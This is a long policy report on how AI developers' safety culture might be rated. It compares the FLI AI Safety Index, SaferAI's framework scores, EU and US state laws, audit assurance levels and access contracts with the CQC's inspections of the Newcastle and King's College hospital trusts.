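Unlike NHS staff, many employees of AI developers own shares in their employer or have a right to them. A bad result could cost them money, so they have a reason to give flattering answers even if nobody can identify them. The survey could ask how much of their wealth depends on the company, and researchers could then compare the answers of people with large and small holdings. This would only be a rough check, because senior people usually own more shares and their seniority may also make them feel safer speaking up. Questions about events would help more than questions about feelings, because it is easier to persuade yourself that the culture is fairly open than to deny that your manager told you last month to drop a concern.

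### How the AI Safety Index works

Nobody publishes such a survey, so outsiders compare AI developers using public-record ratings, which are grades based on published documents, press reports and companies' own answers. The AI Safety Index is one of the broadest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year and released the fourth edition in July 2026.

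Its staff first chose nine companies based on how well their models performed on a public leaderboard in April and whether they were still investing in new ones, making sure to include North America, Europe and Asia. They then used technical reports, policies, news stories and safety test results to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, called domains. They also sent each company a 35-question questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, though Z.ai skipped the section on whistleblowing.

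Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Like CQC inspectors, they compared each company with a written description of each grade rather than with the other companies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The Institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and so on), averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

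| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

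Boyd and colleagues calculated how closely hospital inspectors agreed, but outsiders can't do the same for the Institute's reviewers because it keeps their individual grades confidential. Agreement matters most when a score is near a grade boundary. OpenAI scored 2.28 and needed 2.3 for a C+. If five reviewers graded each domain, two of them each raising one grade from C to C+ would have kept it at a C+. The Institute could, with little effort, publish the grades without the reviewers' names so that other researchers could measure reliability.

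Even perfect agreement among panel members might reflect a shared outlook. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. A panel with a wider range of opinion would make such complaints easier to answer, though people who worry about a danger are more likely to have studied it.

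The index covers far more than culture, including military work, watermarks on AI-generated content, whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the Institute's own questionnaire. The overall grade therefore combines an even broader range of topics than the CQC's leadership rating.

### Judging a reporting culture from news stories

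One of the 37 indicators, on reporting culture, covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear and expect the company to act on them. It is one of four indicators in the governance domain. If a reviewer weighted the four equally, reporting culture would account for about 4% of a company's overall grade.

The Institute's guidance lists sensible evidence for this indicator, such as past cases of whistleblowing, non-disparagement terms, what leaders say about dissent, and departures over safety. Reviewers should count evidence from the past two years twice as heavily as older cases, which gives companies credit for reform. But most of what the Institute found was news coverage of disputes. Its entry for Google DeepMind, for example, describes a sales employee who said that Google had made her redundant for reporting a manager's sexual remarks to clients. A judge dismissed her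 claims. The case is about how Google treats complaints in general and reveals little about what happens when a researcher objects to a model's release.

The Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others noted that at least no incidents had been reported. All three companies got an F for governance as a whole, partly because they had published so little about it.

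This indicator counts few leaks and no recent retaliation cases as signs of a good culture. But silence may only mean that staff are too frightened to talk, as with incident reports, or that no journalist covers the company closely.

The Institute also scores whistleblowing policies out of ten on each of 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company averaged more than 1. Google doesn't publish its policy, but it could score nearly as high as Anthropic, which does, because Google's score depends partly on its own answers to the questionnaire. Every company scored zero for measuring whether its reporting system works. Reviewers also thought that Meta's record of suppressing dissent undermined a reasonable policy, and this counted against its grade.

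The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture, that it cannot verify individual companies' claims, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The regulator that missed the failings at Mid Staffordshire had the same weakness, though the Institute can at least compare the companies' claims with news reports.

### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

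SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing risks from AI, examines only companies' published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded the supporting passage, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore find the passage behind it, which it can't do with the index.

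The scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap was wider for governance, where the median was 20% and the best-practice score was 75%. This gap is hard to excuse because companies can improve governance without a scientific breakthrough.

Risk culture is one of the governance topics, along with decision-making, audit and board oversight. All of these scores depend on what a company has written about itself. For example, Anthropic got 75% on the criterion for a senior executive in charge of risk because its framework describes such a role in detail. Three other companies got 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. A detailed description is better than none because it gives employees and inspectors a named person to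 hold responsible, but it doesn't show whether that person has ever delayed a release.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also found that many commitments bind companies to very little. Frameworks often state that a company "may consider" an important step such as a pause, or will act "as appropriate", and no inspector could show that a company had broken such a promise. They conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' internal work than for holding companies to account.

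The index and the SaferAI scores are not independent. For its safety frameworks domain, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, but its own panel did the grading. Anthropic ranked first in both, but the panel gave it a B- and SaferAI gave it 34%. The two groups assessed different versions of the framework, which may explain some of the gap. Most of it probably comes from where each group set its standard, since SaferAI compared companies with mature industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

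### Grades and weakened pledges

Several AI developers' safety frameworks once included a pledge to pause development if a model approached a specified level of danger. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned theirs. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending partly on competitors. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and Google DeepMind has in effect dropped its pledge.

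These changes are hard to see in the overall grades. Between the winter and summer editions, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's grades didn't change, OpenAI's fell slightly from C+ to C, and Meta's rose from D to D+. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but Anthropic still got the highest framework grade of the nine companies.

Much of this is due to how the scores are averaged. Safety frameworks are one of six domains, so lowering a company's grade there by a whole letter would have reduced its overall score by only 0.17, less than the usual step of 0.3 or 0.4 between grades. Companies also improved in other ways. Anthropic's framework includes outside audits, and Google DeepMind's now covers models used internally. The reviewers could fairly give credit for these improvements, but an average lets a company make up for abandoning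 its most important promise with several smaller improvements. A culture rating could avoid this by ruling out a "good" rating in any year when a company weakened a central commitment without giving a convincing reason.

A company may sometimes have a convincing reason to weaken a commitment. If it pauses alone, it could lose ground to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. The Institute's panel rejects this argument and wants companies to pause regardless of what competitors do, but careful people disagree about that strategy. How the company made the decision would matter more for a culture rating. Inspectors could find out whether the safety team saw the new wording before publication, who objected, and whether anyone answered the objections. Stelling and colleagues, who also found weakened commitments, point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat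 when companies don't publish a record of changes with their reasons.

It is unclear whether the grades slowed this retreat, because there is no similar group of ungraded companies to compare against and commercial pressure was growing throughout. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting internal discussions at companies, and cited the growing number that answer the questionnaire. However, xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not answer this time.

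### What public-record ratings do well

These ratings are quicker to produce than inspection ratings and need few people. The Institute sent out its questionnaire on 20 April 2026, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published the ratings in July. Hospitals often wait longer than that between an inspection and the rating. A small staff and seven reviewers can grade every major developer twice a year, which no inspectorate for AI companies can yet do.

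Public documents also make it easier to assess foreign companies. A British or American inspector would have trouble getting into DeepSeek's offices, but anyone can read what DeepSeek publishes. To make the comparison fairer, the Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards, since Chinese companies may follow official guidance where American ones write voluntary policies. The comparison is still rough, because a company that publishes little may be doing more than outsiders can see.

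Most importantly, the raters don't need anyone's permission. Four of the nine companies ignored the questionnaire and were graded anyway, and a company with a bad grade can't withdraw from the ratings or withhold the result. To count broken commitments, an inspectorate could start from SaferAI's record of each company's written commitments.

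## Legal powers of inspection and access by agreement

An inspector needs either a legal power or the company's permission to read an AI developer's unpublished records, such as the minutes of a release meeting. The CQC has the legal power to read hospitals' internal records. The main laws on AI developers in Europe and the United States give officials much less power, so inside access to these companies still depends mostly on agreement.

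### The CQC's powers

The CQC gets its powers from the *Health and Social Care Act 2008*. Section 62 allows anyone it authorises to enter and inspect premises that an NHS body owns or controls, including a trust's headquarters as well as its wards. Inspectors don't need the trust's consent, though they must show proof of their authority if asked.

Under section 63, inspectors can copy documents, check the computers that hold them and take records away. They can also interview any employee or director in private. Privacy is essential for judging culture, because a nurse is unlikely to report bullying by a manager who is in the room. Section 64 lets the CQC demand documents and information without a visit, and section 65 lets ministers make regulations that require people to explain them.

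Obstructing an inspection without a reasonable excuse is a crime under section 63(7). CQC's *Digital record systems* reminds care providers of this and says they cannot refuse to show inspectors their records. The maximum fine is £2,500 (level 4 on the standard scale), which is trivial for a hospital trust.

The CQC's control over registration is a much bigger threat. Under section 10 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2008*, providing regulated care without registration is a crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison. Section 17 lets the CQC cancel a registration if the provider breaks the relevant rules, including the rules on inspection, and section 18 lets it suspend one. Section 12(5) lets it add conditions at any time, such as a limit on new patients. If the CQC reasonably believes people may be at risk of harm, section 31 lets it suspend the provider or impose conditions immediately.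 In the most serious cases, a magistrate can cancel a registration at once under section 30, without warning the provider.

Closing a hospital would hurt its patients, so the CQC has an additional procedure for trusts. Under section 29A, it can issue a warning notice with a deadline for significant improvement. If the trust misses the deadline, the CQC must consider having NHS England appoint an administrator to run it. A government might want a similar option for an AI developer whose models thousands of businesses use every day, because replacing the company's leaders would cause less disruption than switching off its products.

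Section 46 requires the CQC to review providers' performance, assess it and publish a report. The CQC devises its own indicators of quality after consulting ministers. A trust can appeal to a tribunal against a decision about its registration, but not against a rating or a warning notice. An AI developer with a bad rating would probably want a stronger right of appeal, since it could lose customers or investors over the rating alone.

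### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a company complies with the Act. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

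Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for refusing a demand for information. That would give it a much stronger reason to cooperate than a £2,500 fine would.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives officials no right to enter a company's offices or interview its staff. The Commission could ask for internal messages about a particular decision, but it would have to explain why it needed them to assess compliance. The Act also doesn't provide for a public grade. The Commission has stronger powers under the Digital Services Act of 2022, which lets its officials enter the offices of very large online platforms and search engines and ask staff for explanations.

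Officials may have an indirect right of entry under the AI Act. When a developer sells a product, such as a chatbot, built on its own model, the Act as adopted gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product, including the powers to enter business premises and make unannounced inspections. But an inspection would have to concern the product's compliance with the Act, and a court might not accept that this justifies asking researchers how their managers treat dissent.

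### The Code of Practice on risk culture

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Commitment 8, about responsibility for serious risks, includes a measure on "healthy risk culture". The code gives examples of what this might look like. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about risk. In anonymous surveys, employees say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports without retaliating.

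This list is close to what the CQC looks for in a trust. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the measure on culture, and Meta refused to sign.

It is much harder for outsiders to check whether signatories follow the measure. Signatories share their safety frameworks and model reports with the AI Office, which can ask for more, such as the results of an anonymous staff survey. But the measure gives these surveys only as an example, so a company could reply that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways, and nobody visits to check whether that is true.

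The code also requires the company to have someone check that it manages risk properly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company must assign this job, but can choose who does it, and must have the results reported to its board or an equivalent body. This tells the board, but not the public, whether the company's risk management works.

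### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains the theory behind the law. The companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report also finds that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

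SB 53 gives California officials few ways to assess a company's safety culture. It provides for no inspections and requires no independent audit. If the state's attorney general sued a company for breaking the law, the state could demand internal messages and question employees under oath, as in any civil case. But someone would already have to suspect a violation, whereas routine inspection is meant to find problems that nobody outside the company has noticed.

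New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An early version would have let the attorney general read companies' unredacted safety protocols. In the final version, companies instead send their reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* says the office will publish an anonymised annual report from 2028. That report could describe problems across the industry, but readers could not use it to identify which company to avoid.

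The new office may still become the most interesting American regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The department also supervises banks, so it already employs people who examine companies from the inside. It could probably require developers to report how they handle staff concerns. It is much less clear whether the department could make a rule giving itself the right to enter their offices, and a company would challenge the attempt in court.

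Illinois comes closest to requiring an inspection. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire independent auditors from 2028, who will get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. The auditors must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given the senior people responsible for safety enough power. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) takes this to mean that auditors will ask whether these people have the authority and resources to do their jobs, which is an important part of what a culture rating would cover.

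The company chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. The law does not mention staff interviews. Auditors normally question employees, and it would be hard to judge whether a head of safety has real power without talking to people who have seen them overruled. A company that wanted to limit interviews could still argue that "materials" means only documents.

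*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that auditors will mainly check whether companies follow their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks commit companies to very little, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its framework, however badly it treated its testers.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets, security details and information whose release could endanger the public. State officials also get the redacted version, and if they ask for access to the report, the company can make the same kinds of redactions. It must describe and justify each redaction. The people enforcing the law may therefore need a lawsuit to read the auditor's most serious finding in full.

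Illinois law will also require large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An inspector could easily check whether those updates went out. The law also protects employees who tell the state about a concern over catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may not be protected.

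| | CQC and trusts | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials enter? | Yes (section 62) | Not to inspect a model provider; possibly to inspect its products | No | No clear right | No, but auditors may work on site |
| Can they interview staff in private? | Yes (section 63) | No | No, but protected staff can approach them | No clear right | No, but protected staff can approach them |
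| Can they read internal messages? | Yes (sections 63 and 64) | If needed to assess compliance | Through legal action | Through legal action, and perhaps under new rules | Through legal action; auditors can if "reasonably necessary" |
| Can they publish a grade? | Yes (section 46) | No provision | No provision | No provision | No provision; the company publishes a redacted audit |
| Maximum fine | £2,500 for obstruction | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

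The American fines are small for large developers. All three states define these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest would earn $1 million in about 18 hours. A company with something serious to hide might prefer to pay the fine. A hospital could not make that choice if the CQC used its power to cancel the hospital's registration. Illinois has a requirement similar to registration. From January 2027, a large developer cannot operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the company doesn't have to show that it is well run.

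### Companies in other countries

An AI developer may have its headquarters, computers and most of its staff outside the country that wants to rate it, whereas a hospital trust can't move its hospitals out of England to avoid an inspection. The usual solution is to regulate access to the market. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Commission can therefore send demands to a company in California or Hangzhou and fine it for refusing, but its officials can't enter the company's offices by force.

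Regulating companies through access to a market works best when the market is too valuable for them to leave. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' similar laws as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers will operate in those states as well as nationwide. Several of the companies also have their headquarters in California, so if the state passed a law like the CQC's, its inspectors could easily visit them in person.

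A smaller country has less leverage to demand inspections in exchange for market access. Even the EU, with about 450 million people, had a new model withheld by Meta in 2024 because of what the company called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Britain could pass a law letting inspectors into Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but much of the evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI would be in San Francisco. Market access also gives a country little leverage over models that a company uses internally and never sells, though a culture inspection ought to cover them.

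Chinese developers would be harder still for Western inspectors to reach. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to cooperate with inspections by Chinese officials, but those officials do not publish culture ratings and would be unlikely to share their findings with foreign inspectors. Realistically, each country would inspect the companies on its own territory, using a common standard. Readers would then have to trust that a "good" rating meant the same thing in every country.

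Even in the United States, it is unclear whether the state or federal government would do the inspecting. Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law allows developers to comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits. So far the federal government has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

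### Secrets and constitutional rights

AI developers have some good reasons to keep inspectors out. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without permission and remove its safeguards. A rival would also pay a great deal to know how a company trains its models.

A culture inspector would rarely need either kind of secret. Gomez and colleagues divide the information an auditor might want into four types: structural, such as organisation charts; procedural, such as internal reports; operational, such as incident records and staff interviews; and technical, such as code and logs. Most of the evidence about culture is in the first three types. Incident records could still help an attacker, because they may describe weaknesses the company has not fixed yet.

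Inspectors can reduce this risk by reading the records on the company's premises. Illinois lets developers require this of their auditors and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make theft harder, but they also make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding the company disputes. An inspectorate could ask to keep its notes in a locked room in the building, where the company could not alter them and an appeal panel could read them later. It could also publish a grade immediately and withhold the details of a security weakness until the company had fixed it.

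The CQC's powers extend to patients' medical records, which are highly private, because Parliament decided that inspectors sometimes need them to find poor care. This is a good precedent for letting inspectors see AI developers' sensitive records under strict rules. However, a stolen model could harm a very large number of people, whereas a leaked medical record can badly harm one patient.

In the United States, a company could also object on constitutional grounds. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a workplace safety inspector could not search the working areas of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm without a warrant or the owner's consent. The inspector could get a warrant without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that the visit followed a reasonable general plan. An inspectorate that visited every AI developer on a fixed schedule should be able to meet that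 test. Courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, but AI development has probably not been regulated enough to count as one.

Companies may also argue that forced disclosure violates their freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, the social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish a safety framework could face a similar challenge, though a framework is more factual than those reports.

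A culture rating might be easier to defend in court than a duty to publish, because the inspectorate would be expressing its own opinion of the company. The company would only have to hand over records and let people talk to inspectors. A rule requiring the company to display the grade on its website, as English hospitals must, would be more vulnerable to legal challenge.

### Four levels of assurance

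Without a statute granting access, an inspector needs an agreement with the developer. These agreements vary so much that readers need to know how much the inspector was able to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

AAL-1 reflects the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would make even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

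These levels describe the audit, not the company. An auditor could examine a developer at AAL-2 and find that its managers routinely ignore warnings. A culture rating would therefore need both a grade and an assurance level. Otherwise, an auditor who had seen very little could rate a company "good". The CQC doesn't need to publish a level for each trust because it has the same powers over all of them.

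Assessing culture would require at least AAL-2, since nobody can judge an organisation by studying one of its products. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions, using governance records and staff interviews. Besides regular culture assessments, auditors would do extra reviews after a serious incident or a major release. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A culture rating could lapse if, for example, the head of safety resigned or the company rewrote its safety framework.

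The CQC's leadership inspections would probably reach about AAL-2 on this scale. Inspectors see private records and question staff, but a small team that spends three days with a board cannot rule out determined deception. AAL-2 is therefore a reasonable target for a first culture rating, since waiting for AAL-4 would mean requiring more assurance about AI developers than inspectors get about hospitals.

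### Internal auditors

A company could also have its own staff check how it manages risk. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up internal audit departments, which are already standard in banks and listed companies. The chief auditor reports directly to the board and is supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information. Outside specialists can do some or all of the work.

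Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of governance. Governance audits cover who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the board. They are the cheapest of the three, delay releases the least and stay current the longest. Major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual test of one model would soon be obsolete, which is a good practical reason to rate culture as well.

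Internal auditors know the company well and would pose less of a security risk than outsiders. They could follow a concern for months, whereas a visiting inspector has a few days. But their reports go to the board, so they can't produce a public grade. They also depend on the company for their jobs, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving, founder-led company.

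Internal audit would be most useful combined with outside inspection. An inspector could read the last two years of internal audit reports and check what the board did about each one. If the auditors had warned three times that testers were afraid to object, and the board had only noted the warnings, the inspector would quickly have strong evidence about the culture.

### An industry standards body

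The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed in 2026 would be a more public form of self-regulation. According to Rubio-Licht, the talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Testing models would not reveal much about culture, but in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested something closer to an inspection. He called for outside teams to get "employee-like access" to verify whether companies follow their safety practices and keep their commitments.

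FINRA, the suggested model, is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires most brokerages to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. FINRA also answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without a similar law, an AI standards body could not threaten its members with a comparable penalty, and a company that disliked its rules could leave. The American nuclear industry has a self-regulator that also inspects its members, and a government regulator backs it too.

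### Whether a contract can replace a statute

A company can refuse to sign an access agreement. Four of nine companies ignored even the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. If the companies with the worst cultures are the most likely to refuse, a voluntary scheme will mostly grade the better ones. An inspectorate could publish the refusals and grade those companies on public documents, with the grades clearly marked as such. This would put some pressure on them, but it would not reveal the information they withheld.

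A company can also agree to an inspection and then narrow it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The companies give a similar account, with the Frontier Model Forum describing developers engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Letting the developer choose may be sensible for testing a model, because it knows when a test would be useful, but it would be a bad way to arrange a culture inspection, because the company could choose a quiet month and offer interviews with its happiest teams.

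A well-written contract could prevent much of this by letting the inspector pick interviewees from a full list of staff, visit at short notice and publish the grade without the company's approval. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for all audits, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. If several developers signed the same contract and published it, outsiders could see what the inspector had a right to do and would notice if one company later asked for an exception.

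The hardest problem arises when a company breaks the contract or declines to renew it. If inspectors found something alarming and the company locked them out, they could sue, but a court would be more likely to award them money than to order the company to let them back in. The inspectors might have lost only an unpaid fee, and the people the company had put at risk would have no contract to enforce. The company could therefore choose to pay damages to keep the problem secret. The contract could discourage this by fixing large damages in advance, or by letting the inspectors publish what they had already found, though a company that expected trouble would probably not sign it.

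Agreements have advantages over statutes. A company can invite the same inspectors into its offices in London, San Francisco and Zurich without waiting for three governments to pass laws. Inspections can start next month, and the parties can change a method that isn't working. Staff may also speak more freely to inspectors their employer has invited than to officials who can prosecute the company. For a pilot with two or three willing developers, a contract would probably be better than a statute, because nobody yet knows what the statute should contain.

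Governments can also make agreements harder to refuse or abandon. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public bodies require audits from the companies they buy AI from, so a developer that ended its audit could lose its government contracts. A regulator can turn an agreement into a legal order. When Facebook settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, it accepted a $5 billion penalty and an independent assessor for 20 years. Facebook cannot cancel that arrangement if it dislikes a report. But the Commission only got those terms after accusing the company of breaking an earlier order, so an AI developer with no violation on its record would have little reason to accept similar terms.

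The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require leading developers to have outside evaluators work within their development processes before anything goes wrong. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit organisation, warned that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own, and she wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems that evaluators find. A contract can include that duty too, but the company will have negotiated the wording and can leave the duty out of the next contract.

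## What outsiders have found inside hospitals and AI developers

Inspections cost far more than surveys or document reviews, so they are worthwhile only if inspectors find things that the cheaper methods miss. Inspectors have found such things in some English hospitals, though in one case the public learned of the findings only ten months later. Outsiders also got unusually deep access to AI developers in 2026, but they were there to examine models and data. Most of what the public knows about the culture at these companies still comes from people who have left.

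### What the staff survey missed at Newcastle

The CQC rated the leadership of Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals, a trust with about 14,700 staff, outstanding in 2016 and 2019. Its inspectors returned without notice in June 2023, partly for routine checks and partly because of six whistleblowing concerns about maternity. More whistleblowers then complained about heart and chest surgery, so inspectors examined that department in September. *The Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust Inspection report* (2024) records that the CQC received 69 whistleblowing concerns before and during the inspection, most of them about bullying or fear of reprisals. The CQC had received one in the year to March 2023.

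Inspectors met more than 200 staff in focus groups and ran their own confidential survey, which 2,360 people answered. Some staff said bullying was common and that they were pressured to "turn a blind eye". Of the survey respondents, 38% had witnessed harassment, bullying or abuse by colleagues or managers. Only 27% agreed that the trust took appropriate action when they reported it.

The NHS Staff Survey had shown little sign of this. In 2022, 74% of the trust's staff said they felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, slightly above the national figure of 71%, and the trust was not an outlier on bullying. Only about 16% of staff answered the CQC's survey, and unhappy staff were probably more likely to respond, so 38% may be too high for the trust as a whole. But it represents about 900 people, so even if nobody else had seen any bullying, 6% of the workforce had.

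Inspectors could also check what they heard against the trust's records. They asked for every patient safety concern that had gone to the board in the previous six months, but the trust's answer left out whistleblowing concerns known to the CQC. The trust said it did not routinely include such information in its regular reports, although its own strategy called for combining data from different sources. Inspectors also found a warning about pharmacy staffing from 2008 on the executives' risk register. The trust had listed 19 actions to address it over 15 years but still had significant gaps in reducing the risk.

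Staff had complained that the trust's disciplinary and grievance processes were unfair, so inspectors read nine files. They found that the trust had followed its own procedures and reached appropriate decisions, though it had kept poor notes of some meetings. Nine files are too few to settle whether the processes were fair, but an inspection can produce evidence against a complaint as well as for it.

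The CQC cut the trust's leadership rating from outstanding to inadequate in January 2024, seven months after the first visit and four months after the last (CQC, 2024). By then the trust had a new chief executive, who accepted the findings. The CQC called the change a significant deterioration, but its inspectors noted that the leadership had been fairly stable since 2019. They had rated the leadership of the maternity service good after a visit in January 2023, months before whistleblowers prompted another visit. Either the culture got worse quickly or earlier inspectors had missed the problem, and either would be a good reason not to let an AI developer with an outstanding grade skip its next inspection.

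### A good board meeting and a culture of fear

The CQC inspected King's College Hospital, a London trust with more than 14,000 staff, to see the effect of extensive changes to its board, not in response to a scandal. It had rated the trust's leadership good after an inspection in late 2022, before those changes. According to CQC's *Well-Led assessment report* (2026), inspectors spent 16 to 18 September 2025 on site, held 24 focus groups with 572 staff, and watched board and committee meetings between May and October.

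Inspectors found the directors professional and respectful in those meetings, and organisations that worked with the trust spoke highly of its leaders. Many staff, however, described a culture of fear. They reported bullying and said that senior leaders were hard to reach. They trusted the two full-time Freedom to Speak Up Guardians but had little confidence that the organisation would act on what the guardians passed on. An inspector who had only watched the board and read its policies would have formed far too favourable an impression of the trust.

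After repeated concerns about the culture in its liver and haematology services, the trust had also investigated and made recommendations, but these did not fully take effect and the problems continued. It then began a second round of investigations with more senior clinicians involved. After the first round, the trust could truthfully have announced that it had investigated and taken action, but somebody had to go back and ask to find out that the action had not worked.

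At King's, unlike at Newcastle, the staff survey results were consistent with the inspection. King's had scored below the national average from 2021 to 2024, including the year inspectors rated its leadership good. In the 2025 survey, only 50% of staff were confident about speaking up and about the trust addressing their concerns, even after most of its scores had improved significantly. Inspectors also found reasons for the low scores, such as staff who had raised a problem and never heard what happened.

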